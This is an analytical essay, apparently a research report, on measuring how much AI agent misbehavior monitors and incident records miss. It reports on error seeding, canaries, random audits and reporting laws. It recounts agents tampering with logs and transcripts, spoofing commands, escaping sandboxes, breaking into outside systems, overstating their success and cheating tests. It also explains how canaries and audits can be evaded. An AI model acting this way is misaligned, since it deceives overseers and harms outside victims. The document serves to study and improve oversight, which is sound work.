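Some attempts to interfere with oversight have been easy to recognize too. Besides trying to alter their own logs, OpenAI's agents have tried to weaken the monitoring of internal work. Their reasoning remained transparent in these cases, according to 凤凰网, and METR found no evidence that agents had successfully tampered with it. All these cases were detected, so they show that severe misbehavior can be easy to spot, but not how often it is.

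AISI defines an AI system's monitorability as the extent to which monitors can catch it misbehaving. In the sandbox results, monitorability was lowest for misbehavior that takes only a few ordinary-looking actions. How severe such misbehavior can be depends largely on how much access a company gives its agents. An agent allowed to change important systems may need only one action to cause serious harm, and the monitor would have only one chance to recognize it.

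### Failures that nobody is hiding

A monitor can also miss misbehavior that is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the examples it was trained on. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called MOOD to measure this. Commercial monitors are trained on so much data that it is hard to find failures unlike anything in it, so the researchers trained their own monitors on a restricted set of about 85,000 conversations. They then tested these monitors on seven kinds of failure left out of the training data, including jailbreaks, insecure code, extreme flattery and lies about using tools.

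The monitors were guard models, which classify conversations as safe or unsafe. At a threshold that flagged few ordinary safe conversations, they caught an average of 39% of the unfamiliar failures. The test conversations were fixed in advance, so no agent was adapting its behavior to get past the monitor. Some of these conversations depicted deception, but it was aimed at a user in the conversation.

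In one example, a guard model was trained on data that included conversations in which an assistant used tools. The tools always worked, and these conversations were labeled safe. In the test conversation, a tool failed and the assistant told the user that it had worked. The guard model did not flag the lie, apparently because it had learned that conversations involving tools are safe.

Feng and colleagues tried adding detectors that flag unfamiliar conversations, whether or not they look unsafe. One used a language model to measure how improbable the text was. Another measured how far the model's internal representation of a conversation was from those of the training examples. The best combination raised recall from 39% to 45%, so more than half of the failures still went undetected. But adding such a detector helped more than using a guard model 20 times as large. A more capable monitor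 may therefore prevent only some of these misses.

A detector that flags whatever is unfamiliar also produces false positives, since most unusual conversations are harmless. To measure this, the researchers included ordinary safe conversations translated into Swahili. They suggest adding harmless anomalies to the training data so that the detector stops flagging them. The trade-off between misses and false positives would remain, and *AutoMonitor-Bench* found it in most of the monitors it tested.

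The monitors that companies use were trained on many more kinds of misbehavior, so the 39% is not an estimate of their recall. MOOD also does not grade failures by severity, so it cannot show whether the missed ones are worse. But it does show that misbehavior can have a low detection probability even when the agent is not clever or evasive. A developer can add a new kind of failure to a monitor's training data only after someone has noticed or imagined it. Until then, the monitor is likely to miss a larger share of it than of familiar misbehavior, however severe it is.

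## Do incident records leave out the most serious incidents?

Before an AI incident can appear in a public database, someone has to notice that something happened, recognize it as misbehavior by an AI system, and report it, and the database's maintainers have to include it. An incident can drop out at any of these stages, and the chances of passing each one multiply. Suppose people notice 90% of a certain kind of incident but trace only 20% of those to an AI system. If companies report half of those and the maintainers include half of the reports, the database will contain 4.5% of the incidents.

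Severity can help or hurt at every stage.

| Stage | How severity can help | How severity can hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices | Damage and outages attract attention | A dangerous act that has not yet caused harm may leave nothing to see |
| Someone recognizes AI misbehavior | Investigators put more work into finding the cause | A serious intrusion can look like the work of human hackers |
| The company reports it | The law may require it, and victims may find out anyway | The company risks lawsuits and embarrassment |
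| A database records it | Researchers and journalists prefer striking cases | Companies may withhold the details that a database needs |

The last of these problems is already visible. METR's catalogue of agent incidents includes public cases only if their descriptions are detailed enough. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes its cases in less detail than usual, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in the US government websites that some of them involved.

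### Noticed but not recognized

The break-in at Hugging Face shows how an incident can go unrecognized at first. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers on July 11, 2026, and the intrusion lasted until July 13. Hugging Face noticed and announced a security incident on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

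By July 19, agents were attacking OpenAI's internal systems, and that day a security tool picked up unusual requests. These requests, rather than the break-in, triggered the alert that led OpenAI to its own agents. On July 20, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the same credentials after the attack, so the companies realized they were probably investigating the same incident.

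OpenAI had also seen at least three earlier signs of trouble. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorized message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, an alert led staff to an evaluation in which agents were exchanging messages through Artifactory, a service that supplies software packages. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On July 5, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken over Artifactory with administrator privileges. Staff took the service offline and blocked the routes the agents had used, but the leaders responsible for incident response still did not recognize how significant the messages were. The evaluations resumed on July 7, and agents found a new way out the next day.

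OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. A more sensitive detector would have made little difference, because people had already seen the behavior and misjudged how serious it was.

### How long did discovery take?

OpenAI's announcement on July 21 prompted Anthropic's first search for unauthorized access by Claude. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the search began on July 23 and by the next day had found three intrusions, the earliest from April.

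Anthropic had reached two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed the intrusions, even though severe intrusions should attract their victims' attention. In one incident, Claude extracted credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, it published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software. The package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour before PyPI's automated security removed it, and the removal did not reveal that an AI system had written it.

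The third organization may have noticed the intrusion, and two victims are too few to show how often victims miss one. Still, an incident may go undiscovered even when it has an outside victim.

Anthropic's October report added less serious cases, such as Claude exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes another, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 told a police department that it might have information about a homicide. It claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description, and left the name and contact fields blank. Fortune reported that Philadelphia police said the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip was unacceptable.

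Some misbehavior is detected much faster. OpenAI has described an agent that used DNS, the internet's system for looking up addresses, to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but stopping the run still took 2.5 hours.

| Incident | Start | Discovery | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent contacts an outside chatbot | Not published | Monitor flags it | Under 15 minutes |
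| Break-in at Hugging Face | July 11 | OpenAI links it to its agents on July 20 | 9 days |
| OpenAI agents' message board | May 12 | A team sees an agent using it around May 26 | About 2 weeks |
| Earliest intrusion by Claude | April | Anthropic finds it on July 24 | 12 to 16 weeks |
| False police tip by Claude | July | Anthropic finds and reports it | About 2 months |

The delays don't rise or fall consistently with severity. The most serious incident took days to trace and the false tip took months, but the intrusions by Claude also took months. The fastest discovery came from a monitor that was already running, and the slowest from a search that began only after another company's announcement. Five cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that the delay may depend more on whether anyone is looking than on how serious the incident is.

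An average of such delays would also be too short, because it would leave out incidents nobody has found yet. In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reported a search of recent internal evaluations that found no model breaking out of its sandbox. Models had made use of several configuration mistakes, but none of these led to a compromise of outside systems. This makes a large backlog of undiscovered breakouts at Anthropic less likely, at least in the evaluations it searched.

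### Are current agents bad at concealment?

In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, an essay for METR, Rein (2026) writes that current AI systems still seem relatively bad at hiding misbehavior from human reviewers, citing the many traces that recent incidents left in the agents' reasoning and in logs. METR's catalogue seems to support this. Although 25 of its 44 incidents involved both overreach and deception, METR judged that only 5 incidents involved steps by the agent that could have fooled the user even on closer review, and that no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased logs.

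However, the catalogue is not a random sample. METR took 18 of the incidents from its own tests, choosing the most interesting after quickly reviewing cheating attempts, more than 100 of which succeeded. Another 24 came from public documents (21 from Anthropic's reports on three models and 3 from an OpenAI blog post), and 2 came from companies that shared them anonymously. Anthropic's large share probably reflects how much it publishes more than how its models behave.

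The catalogue also contains a tiny share of known misbehavior. Besides monitor evasion, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found that agents severely overstated their success in roughly 170 of its 8,600 coding sessions (about 2%). In one session, an agent announced that it had converted a set of tests after deleting one it couldn't convert. These cases might not meet METR's criteria, but searching ordinary logs produces a very different record from collecting notable incidents.

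If the 44 incidents were a random sample, finding no effective erasure among them would mean, with 95% confidence, that it occurs in fewer than 6.6% of all incidents. But effective erasure makes an incident less likely to enter the catalogue. Suppose an ordinary incident has a 50% chance of entering and one with effective erasure has a 2% chance. Finding none among the 44 would then be compatible with effective erasure in up to 64% of all incidents.

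A rate that high is implausible for other reasons. If agents often tried to erase evidence and succeeded one time in ten, there would be nine failed attempts for every success, and many of the failures would leave traces. If agents' skill at concealment improves gradually, there should also be some partial successes before any perfect ones. Rein's conclusion therefore has more support than the absence of successful cases alone would give it. It is weakest for an agent that would attempt concealment only when almost certain to succeed, because that agent would rarely fail.

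Some evidence does not depend on catching agents. A METR researcher playing a misbehaving AI inside Anthropic disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort, though monitoring the researcher's notes would have revealed the plan almost immediately. Rein warns that logs help only if agents can't tamper with them, and recommends treating the systems that record and display agents' actions as critical to security.

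### Looking through the full logs

Searching complete logs is a better test of concealment than a catalogue, because it can include agents whose misbehavior nobody had noticed individually. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes such a search after the Hugging Face break-in. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board, which about 1,200 agents had used. OpenAI had selected most of the transcripts by searching for agents that had used the board, whether or not they had tried to hide anything.

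At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. They eventually found a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. In one test, the transcript showed a command that should have printed "REAL," but the output was "SPOOFTEST." The investigators found clear evidence of this technique in 96 transcripts. All the cases they saw were small, obvious tests, and wherever they saw agents reason about tampering, the agents aimed to fool an automated scorer rather than people.

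This supports Rein's view. Hundreds of agents worked together and many aimed to change the record, but the investigators found no large-scale success. If any agent had erased all evidence of its tampering, the investigators would also expect to see attempts of intermediate sophistication, and they saw none.

But the search also had gaps. The AI classifier that found the 96 transcripts missed tampering by the agent that had started the message board, so the true number is probably higher. The investigators estimated that they had a bit over 90% of the relevant agents' activity. Some of the rest was lost when an agent's computing environment reset, which wiped the recent part of its transcript. Some agents tried to cause these resets. METR is fairly confident that they failed during the period it studied, but a successful attempt would have erased some of the evidence that it had happened.

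The message board may also have changed before anyone saved it. OpenAI copied it on July 20, a day after agents gained access that could have let them delete messages. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the copy, but could not rule it out.

The three reviewers also had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. When an agent in the incident submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, the reviewing agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. A log search can therefore miss misbehavior that is in the logs, and it may miss more when the behavior comes with a plausible innocent explanation.

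Full logs can also reveal trends that don't show up in a total count. OpenAI searched the records of one of the training runs behind the model that drove the attack. The overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but the rate of more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

### When does a company have to report?

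OpenAI's handling of the German wiki incident shows how much discretion companies have had over reporting incidents. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, outside researchers linked posts on the wiki to OpenAI, partly through internet addresses associated with the company. When an administrator began deleting pages in alphabetical order, one agent made a backup with a name starting with "ZZZ" so that it would last longer. TechRadar reports that OpenAI later said neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment found in training, testing or use.

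California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident involve actual harm, such as an injury caused by loss of control of a model. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring. It applies only outside tests designed to provoke such behavior, and only if the deception shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The developer has to make that judgment before reporting, so a near miss that injures nobody could easily go unreported. The reports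 are also confidential, though the state is due to begin publishing anonymized annual summaries in 2027.

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models to track, document and report serious incidents without undue delay. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice sets more specific deadlines. For a serious cybersecurity breach, the first report is due within five days of the company learning that its model was involved. It is less clear how far the duty extends to models used only internally, like the one that drove the attack on Hugging Face.

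Under both laws, the reporting deadline runs from when the company discovers or becomes aware of an incident. If Claude's intrusion in April had met California's definition, Anthropic's 15 days would have begun on July 24. These deadlines can stop a company from hiding an incident it knows about, but they do little about incidents it has not found, and they could discourage it from looking. To limit this problem, the EU requires companies to track incidents, and California requires large developers to publish how they identify them.

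According to The Decoder, METR has proposed that companies systematically log incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers. Such logs would help most in cases like OpenAI's, where different teams saw early warnings at different times and didn't realize they were connected.

### Do people report serious crimes more often?

Criminologists have long known that police records leave out many crimes. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics therefore runs the National Crime Victimization Survey, which asks a large random sample of people whether they were victims of a crime and whether anyone told the police. Its 2022 results show how reporting varied.

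| Crime | Share reported to police |
|---|---|
| Motor vehicle theft | 81% |
| Robbery | 64% |
| Aggravated assault | 50% |
| Burglary | 45% |
| Simple assault | 37% |
| Rape or sexual assault | 21% |

More serious crimes are sometimes more likely to be reported. Police learned of half of aggravated assaults, which involve a weapon or serious injury, but 37% of simple assaults. Yet rape and sexual assault had the lowest reporting rate in the table. That rate varies a lot from year to year because the survey finds few cases, but underreporting of sexual violence is a long-standing problem.

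Car theft probably has the highest reporting rate because owners need a police report to claim on their insurance. Victims of sexual violence often have reasons to stay silent, such as shame, fear of the offender or doubt that the police will help. Reporting seems to depend on what people expect to gain or lose as well as on how severe the crime was. Unless the law changes its incentives, an AI company also has reasons to stay silent about an embarrassing incident and little to gain by disclosing it.

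The survey also misses murders, because the victims cannot answer it. Police records of murder are much more complete, since a death or disappearance usually leads to an investigation. Log searches can similarly miss misbehavior if an agent has destroyed its logs, and outside evidence of harm may then be the only way to discover what it did.

### The record of drug side effects

Doctors can report suspected side effects to regulators, but most do not. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies that compared official reports with more thorough counts. In the typical study, 94% of side effects had gone unreported.

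In five studies of general practice, the median share of side effects that went unreported was 95% overall and 80% for serious or severe ones. Doctors were thus about four times as likely to report a serious case as side effects in general. In five hospital studies, the median for serious or severe cases was 95%, the same as for all side effects in general practice.

A record can miss most serious cases and still make them look more common than they are. Suppose 100 of 1,000 side effects are serious, and doctors report 20% of the serious ones and 5% of the others. The record will contain 20 serious cases and 45 milder ones. Serious cases will make up 31% of the record, compared with 10% in reality, even though 80 of them are missing. Similarly, a list of AI incidents could be full of alarming cases and still leave out most of the serious ones.

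Doctors can also fail to recognize that a drug caused a serious harm. A doctor who sees a patient with a rare liver disease may suspect a new drug, but a heart attack in an older patient has many ordinary explanations. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004 after a randomized trial found more heart attacks and strokes among patients who took it than among similar patients who did not. Each heart attack was severe and hard to overlook, but it took a comparison between groups to show that the drug was responsible. A company can just as easily mistake an AI agent's intrusion for the work of human hackers, because it faces them all the time.

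## Can planted cases, canaries and random audits show how much is missed?

To learn how much misbehavior its detectors miss, a company needs evidence beyond the cases they catch. It can insert known examples of misbehavior among real activity (planted cases), set out decoys, such as fake passwords, that no legitimate action should touch (canaries), or have reviewers read a random sample of the activity that a detector passed as harmless (random audits). Each method depends on an assumption that evasive misbehavior can violate.

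### Error seeding

During the Cold War, operators of SAGE, an American air defense system, spent hours watching radar screens for aircraft that hardly ever appeared. The system added fake aircraft to the screens, which kept the operators alert and showed how many of the fakes they noticed. In 1970, the computer scientist Gerald Weinberg suggested testing programmers similarly, by secretly adding errors to a program and recording how many they found. In 1972, Harlan Mills of IBM described how to use planted errors to estimate how many real ones remained.

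Suppose testers plant S errors and find s of them, along with n real errors. If real and planted errors are equally easy to find, the estimated number of real errors is:

N = n × S/s

The formula also applies to a monitor of AI agents. If the monitor catches 160 of 200 planted cases, its recall on them is 80%. If it also finds 40 real cases, the estimated total is 50 real cases, which would mean it missed 10. Allowing for chance, the true total could be roughly 43 to 58.

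The error is much larger if real cases are harder to catch than planted ones. Let k be the monitor's recall on real cases divided by its recall on planted ones. The corrected estimate is nS/(ks). If the monitor catches real cases half as often as planted ones, k is 0.5 and the estimate is 100 real cases, which means the monitor missed 60 cases instead of 10. Testers can't work out k from these results, because that requires knowing how many real cases there were.

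Weinberg admitted that planted bugs would not imitate real ones as well as the radar system imitated aircraft. AI agents add a further problem because, unlike bugs, they might choose where to misbehave. In the earlier choice model, where an agent misbehaves only when it expects to go undetected, randomly placed test cases gave a recall of 50%, but detectors caught only 12.5% of real attempts. This gives a k of 0.25, which would raise the estimate to 200 real cases.

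Testers can do better by planting several kinds of cases and making a separate estimate for each. The table splits the same 200 planted and 40 real cases into crude and evasive ones.

| | Planted | Planted cases caught | Real cases found | Estimated real cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | 160 | 156 (97.5%) | 30 | 31 |
| Evasive | 40 | 4 (10%) | 10 | 100 |
| Both, estimated together | 200 | 160 (80%) | 40 | 50 |

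The separate estimates add up to 131 real cases, well over twice the combined estimate. But the estimate for evasive cases is very rough. Catching 4 of 40 planted cases is compatible with a recall of about 3% to 24%, which implies about 40 to 360 real evasive cases. Planting more evasive cases would narrow that range.

If the monitor had found no real evasive cases, the formula would give an estimate of zero, whatever the monitor's recall. But if there were 28 real cases, a monitor with 10% recall would have about a 5% chance of missing them all. Planted cases are still useful here because they measure recall, which helps show how many real cases the monitor could have missed.

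### Synthetic attacks at OpenAI and Anthropic

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a fellowship report from the AI governance research organization GovAI, describes how the two companies use planted cases. Both create synthetic attacks, transcripts in which an agent does the kind of harm a misaligned model might do, and check whether their monitors flag them. The monitoring is offline, meaning it reviews actions after an agent has taken them.

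Constructed cases are attractive because they provide ground truth. Apollo Research's *All Monitoring Papers* points out that researchers who design the task can establish with certainty whether the failure they want to detect is present. They can do this for harmful actions, but much less reliably for deceptive intent.

GovAI concludes that outsiders can't judge from published information how well either company's monitoring works. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how often those attacks reach a human reviewer. Later filters can discard flagged transcripts before a reviewer sees them.

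Suppose a monitor flags 90% of synthetic attacks and later filters discard a third of those, leaving 60% to reach human review. If reviewers escalate 80% of the attacks they see, the whole process catches 48%. If the monitor covers only 95% of the agents' activity, that falls to about 46%, roughly half of the 90% that the company would have published.

OpenAI has reported that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI objects that this means little if employees catch only obvious misbehavior. For example, if there are 40 obvious cases and 60 subtle ones, a monitor that catches all the obvious cases and 10% of the subtle ones has a recall of 46%. If employees flag ten cases, all of them obvious, the monitor will still have flagged all ten.

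OpenAI said in a statement quoted by SecurityBrief New Zealand that its monitor has also found cases that would probably have gone unnoticed otherwise. This supports GovAI's point, because it means that employees miss some cases. It also shows that the monitor improves on relying on employees, but not how many cases both missed.

GovAI recommends that companies publish four figures:

- the share of model outputs that they monitor, for each type of deployment
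- the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review
- the share of those attacks that reviewers escalate
- the time between an attack and its detection

GovAI also recommends that companies make synthetic attacks resemble the real attacks they are worried about, because otherwise outsiders can learn little from the figures on review and escalation. This is the hardest recommendation to follow, since nobody has a representative set of real attacks to compare the synthetic ones with.

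The choice of test cases can greatly change the measured miss rate. In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) found that one monitor's miss rate ranged from 0.5% to 23.0% depending on how they selected the test cases. If that monitor had found 40 real cases, the error-seeding formula would give an estimate of less than one missed case at the lower rate and about 12 at the higher rate.

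A monitor's recall on planted cases can also depend on who wrote them. Language models tend to judge an action more leniently when it appears to be their own. If the monitor and the agent are the same model, the monitor may be more lenient with the agent's real misbehavior than with planted cases that another model wrote. Its recall on the planted cases would then be higher than its recall on real misbehavior.

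OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes a system with several automated stages before a human responds. Probes first check the model's internal activations, then a model reviews the activity and an agent investigates it. OpenAI tests this system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also uses red-teaming and audits of current internal traffic. Recorded incidents are realistic, but they include only misbehavior that somebody noticed.

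Feeding a synthetic transcript straight to a monitor tests only the monitor, while planting a case in live traffic also tests whether that traffic reaches the monitor and how staff respond to the alert. Testing the staff's response would have mattered in the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, when people saw warnings and misjudged them. However, reviewers who know about planted cases may dismiss a real alert as a drill.

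A bad result on planted cases is easier to interpret than a good one. If a monitor misses a crude attack, it has a weakness that needs fixing, even if such attacks are rare. But a 99% catch rate on synthetic attacks could mean either that the monitor is excellent or that its developers wrote attacks that are easy to catch.

### Canaries

A security team might leave a fake password in a folder where an agent works and set an alarm to go off when anyone tries to log in with it. No task requires this password, so an agent that uses it is almost certainly doing something it shouldn't.

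Let q be the share of runs in which an agent tries to gain unauthorized access, t the chance that such a run touches the canary, and f the chance that a harmless run touches it by accident. When the alarm goes off, the probability that the run involved misbehavior is:

qt / [qt + (1 − q)f]

Suppose q is 1 in 1,000, t is 20% and f is 1 in 100,000. An alarm raises the probability of misbehavior from 0.1% to about 95%. If the run ends without an alarm, the probability falls only to 0.08%, because 80% of misbehaving runs never touch the canary.

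Alarms are strong evidence only if accidental contact is very rare. If f were 1 in 1,000, an alarm would raise the probability to just 17%. Agents often read every file in a folder while looking for something else, so opening a file that contains a fake password is much weaker evidence than trying to log in with the password.

Canaries can also be used to estimate how many runs involved misbehavior. The estimate is the number of runs that set off an alarm divided by t, the share of misbehaving runs that set one off. If three runs set off an alarm and t is 20%, the estimate is 15. The company has to know t to do this. It could have a test agent attempt break-ins and count how often it touches a canary. But, as with planted cases, the test agent may behave differently from an agent that misbehaves on its own.

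An agent that can recognize canaries will lower t, the chance that a run involving misbehavior touches one. If 15 runs involve misbehavior and t is 20%, the chance that none of them touches a canary is only 3.5%. If agents recognize and avoid 90% of the canaries they would otherwise have touched, t falls to 2%, and the chance of no alarms rises to 74%. A company that still assumed a t of 20% would probably see no alarms and conclude that its agents were behaving well.

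It is unclear whether current agents would avoid a decoy. GPT-6 Astra usually recognized AISI's simulated challenges as fake but still attacked in about a third of runs. But Claude Fable 5.2 cheated less when a task mentioned a benchmark, which suggests that it would be more careful around an obvious trap.

AI companies have particular trouble keeping canaries secret because their agents work on internal code and documentation. An agent with access to the monitoring code might find out where the canaries are. Developers also shouldn't penalize models in training for touching canaries, because that could teach a model to avoid decoys while still misusing real passwords, much as Ofria's digital organisms evolved to replicate slowly only in the test environment.

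Security teams have long used canaries against human intruders, but how well they work against AI agents is less clear. GovAI's summary of how OpenAI and Anthropic assess their offline monitoring describes synthetic attacks and gives no figures for canaries. Recent incidents suggest that canaries could help, since Claude and OpenAI's agents both took credentials from organizations they broke into. A fake credential stored among the real ones might have alerted one of those organizations as soon as an agent tried to use it.

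Even a perfect decoy can detect only some kinds of misbehavior. An agent that lies about its results or plants a flaw in code has no reason to touch a fake password, so t is close to zero in these cases.

### Random audits

Planted cases and canaries both rely on a guess about what real misbehavior looks like, but auditors who sample at random don't need that guess to choose what to check. If they draw the sample after the agents have finished, the agents can't confine their misbehavior to transcripts that nobody will read.

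Suppose agents produce 1,000,000 transcripts. A monitor flags 1,000 of them, and reviewers find that 400 of these are real cases of misbehavior. Auditors then read 2,000 of the 999,000 unflagged transcripts, chosen at random, and find two more cases. The estimated number of missed cases is:

M = U × x/m

The estimated number of missed cases is M = U × x/m, where U is the number of unflagged transcripts, m is the number of those that auditors read, and x is the number of cases they find. In this example, M is 999,000 × 2/2,000, or about 1,000. Recall is the 400 detected cases divided by the estimated total of 1,400, or about 29%.

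The estimate is very uncertain because it depends on just two cases. The 95% interval for the number of misses runs from about 120 to 3,600, so recall could be anywhere from about 10% to 77%.

Even if the audit had found no cases in 2,000 transcripts, the rate could still have been as high as 0.15% by the rule of three. At that rate, there would be about 1,500 missed cases among the unflagged transcripts, and recall would be 21%.

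Reading more transcripts helps, but it is slow. At 15 minutes per transcript, reading 2,000 takes 500 hours, and reading 20,000 takes 5,000 hours, about two and a half years of work for one person. Records of long agent tasks could take much longer.

Stratified sampling can get more information from the same amount of reading. Auditors divide the unflagged transcripts into groups and draw a random sample from each. They estimate the number of misses in each group with the same formula and add up the results. They can therefore read a larger share of the transcripts in groups where they expect more misbehavior without overstating how common it is overall.

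One way to form the groups is to use a monitor that gives every transcript a suspicion score. Suppose 800 of the missed cases are among the 10,000 unflagged transcripts with the highest scores, just below the threshold for flagging. Another way is to set aside transcripts where the misbehavior was impossible, for instance because the agent had no tools. Suppose this leaves 99,000 unflagged transcripts. The table shows typical results.

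| Unflagged transcripts in the audit | Cases found | Estimated misses | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 from all 999,000 | 2 | 999 | 10% to 77% |
| 500 from the 10,000 with the highest scores and 1,500 from the rest | 40 and 0 | 800 | about 10% to 41% |
| 2,000 from the 99,000 where misbehavior was possible | 20 | 990 | 21% to 40% |
| 20,000 from all 999,000 | 20 | 999 | 21% to 40% |

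Grouping by score lowers the top of the interval from 77% to about 41%, because the auditors can now be sure that the monitor missed hundreds of cases. The bottom hardly moves, because the low-scoring group is so large that finding no misbehavior in 1,500 of its transcripts is still compatible with about 2,000 misses. Evasive cases are likely to be in this group, since misbehavior that looks harmless to a monitor will get a low score.

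Excluding transcripts where the misbehavior was impossible works as well as reading ten times as many transcripts, but only if the auditors are right about what was impossible. OpenAI's agents repeatedly found unauthorized routes to the internet, and an audit that skipped every agent without official internet access would have missed these cases.

### What the auditor cannot recognize

The calculation so far assumes that auditors recognize misbehavior whenever they read it. If they recognize only a share a of the cases they read, the estimated number of misses becomes U × x/(m × a). If a is 50%, the two cases in the original audit imply about 2,000 misses, and estimated recall falls from 29% to 17%.

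If auditors can't recognize a kind of misbehavior, reading more transcripts won't help them find it. Suppose the monitor misses 1,000 crude cases and 5,000 evasive ones, and the auditors recognize only the crude ones. If they read all 999,000 unflagged transcripts, they would find 1,000 misses and calculate a recall of 29%, with no sampling error, when the true recall is about 6%.

This is a realistic worry, since human auditors struggled to find sabotage in machine-learning experiments even with an AI assistant. Tampering with the record is worse, because an auditor who relied on one of the transcripts that agents falsified in the Hugging Face incident would have read about something that never happened.

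A few false positives can also greatly inflate an audit's estimate of missed cases. If auditors mistake one harmless transcript in 1,000 for misbehavior, they will find about two "cases" in 2,000 transcripts even if the monitor missed nothing. Scaled up to a million transcripts, that gives an estimate of 1,000 misses when the true number is zero. Having a second person check every find takes little work because there are so few.

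Companies could use language models as auditors to read far more transcripts. That would reduce sampling error, but a model similar to the monitor would probably miss the same cases. A company could measure its auditors' recall by planting cases in the sample they read. The result would again depend on how closely the planted cases resembled real ones, although auditors who missed most of the planted cases would clearly have a problem.

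An audit is therefore best at finding mistakes that a careful reader would not make. Monitors make many such mistakes. For example, one flagged nothing suspicious when an agent slowed down the scorer's clock.

### Evaluators inside the companies

A company that writes its own planted cases and audits its own transcripts can make its monitoring look better than it is, deliberately or by accident. Apollo Research proposes embedded evaluations, in which independent evaluators work inside a developer and test its safety claims. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that leading AI companies committed in September to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's.

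External evaluators have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. These tests also can't show whether a company's monitors cover all its agents or how its staff respond to an alert.

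Apollo's design starts from specific claims that the developer makes, which evaluators then try to verify or refute. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the developer's control over it or its successors:

- Training did not reward subversion.
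- Strong evaluations and red-teaming suggest that the model has no tendency toward it.
- The model never attempted it while working inside the company.
- The developer would detect subversive reasoning.

The claim that the model never attempted subversion is only as good as the evidence that the developer would have detected an attempt. Planted cases and audits could provide some of that evidence. In their claims about monitoring, monika_j and Hobbhahn likewise ask whether the company would notice an agent subverting a monitor and disclose the incident appropriately. They leave out measures that contain an agent, such as sandboxes.

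Outside evaluators could improve all three methods by writing planted cases that the monitor's developers have never seen, placing canaries without telling the teams that train the agents, and drawing the random sample themselves. A random sample drawn by METR would have strengthened its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI selected most of the transcripts.

Apollo has an interest in the idea because it wants to become an embedded evaluator and has announced a pilot with OpenAI. But support is much wider. More than 100 researchers, practitioners and leaders of organizations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter calling on all leading AI companies to embed evaluators. The signatories want evaluators to have full editorial control, no other significant business with the companies, and no payment that depends on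 their findings. They also want companies to embed several organizations and let them publish their disagreements.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that the assessments cover the monitoring of internal agents, the agents' permissions and security controls, and model alignment. It also recommends that they run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate serious concerns. Continuous access would suit random audits because evaluators could add to their sample every month and narrow the uncertainty interval, provided the monitor and the agents did not change too much in the meantime.

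Rein and Kaufman's exercise at OpenAI shows that companies can give outsiders this kind of access. Their 61-page internal report dealt mainly with coverage and with whether agents could disable or subvert the monitoring system, so the exercise did not mainly test recall.

Apollo warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings when deciding what to build. Independence also doesn't make an evaluator better at recognizing misbehavior. If company staff and outside evaluators both see nothing wrong in a transcript, the agent may still have fooled them.

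## Can the overlap between detectors count what all of them missed?

Capture-recapture estimates the size of a hidden population from the overlap between incomplete lists of it. A company with two detectors could try it without planting any cases, because it measures each detector against real cases that the other caught instead of made-up examples.

Biologists developed the method to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, then catch a second sample. If half of the marked animals turn up again, the second sample probably contains about half of the population. Fewster (2015) explains in *Capture Recapture* that biologists can use the animals they catch to see how often each attempt missed one, and from that estimate how many they never caught.

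### The two-list estimate

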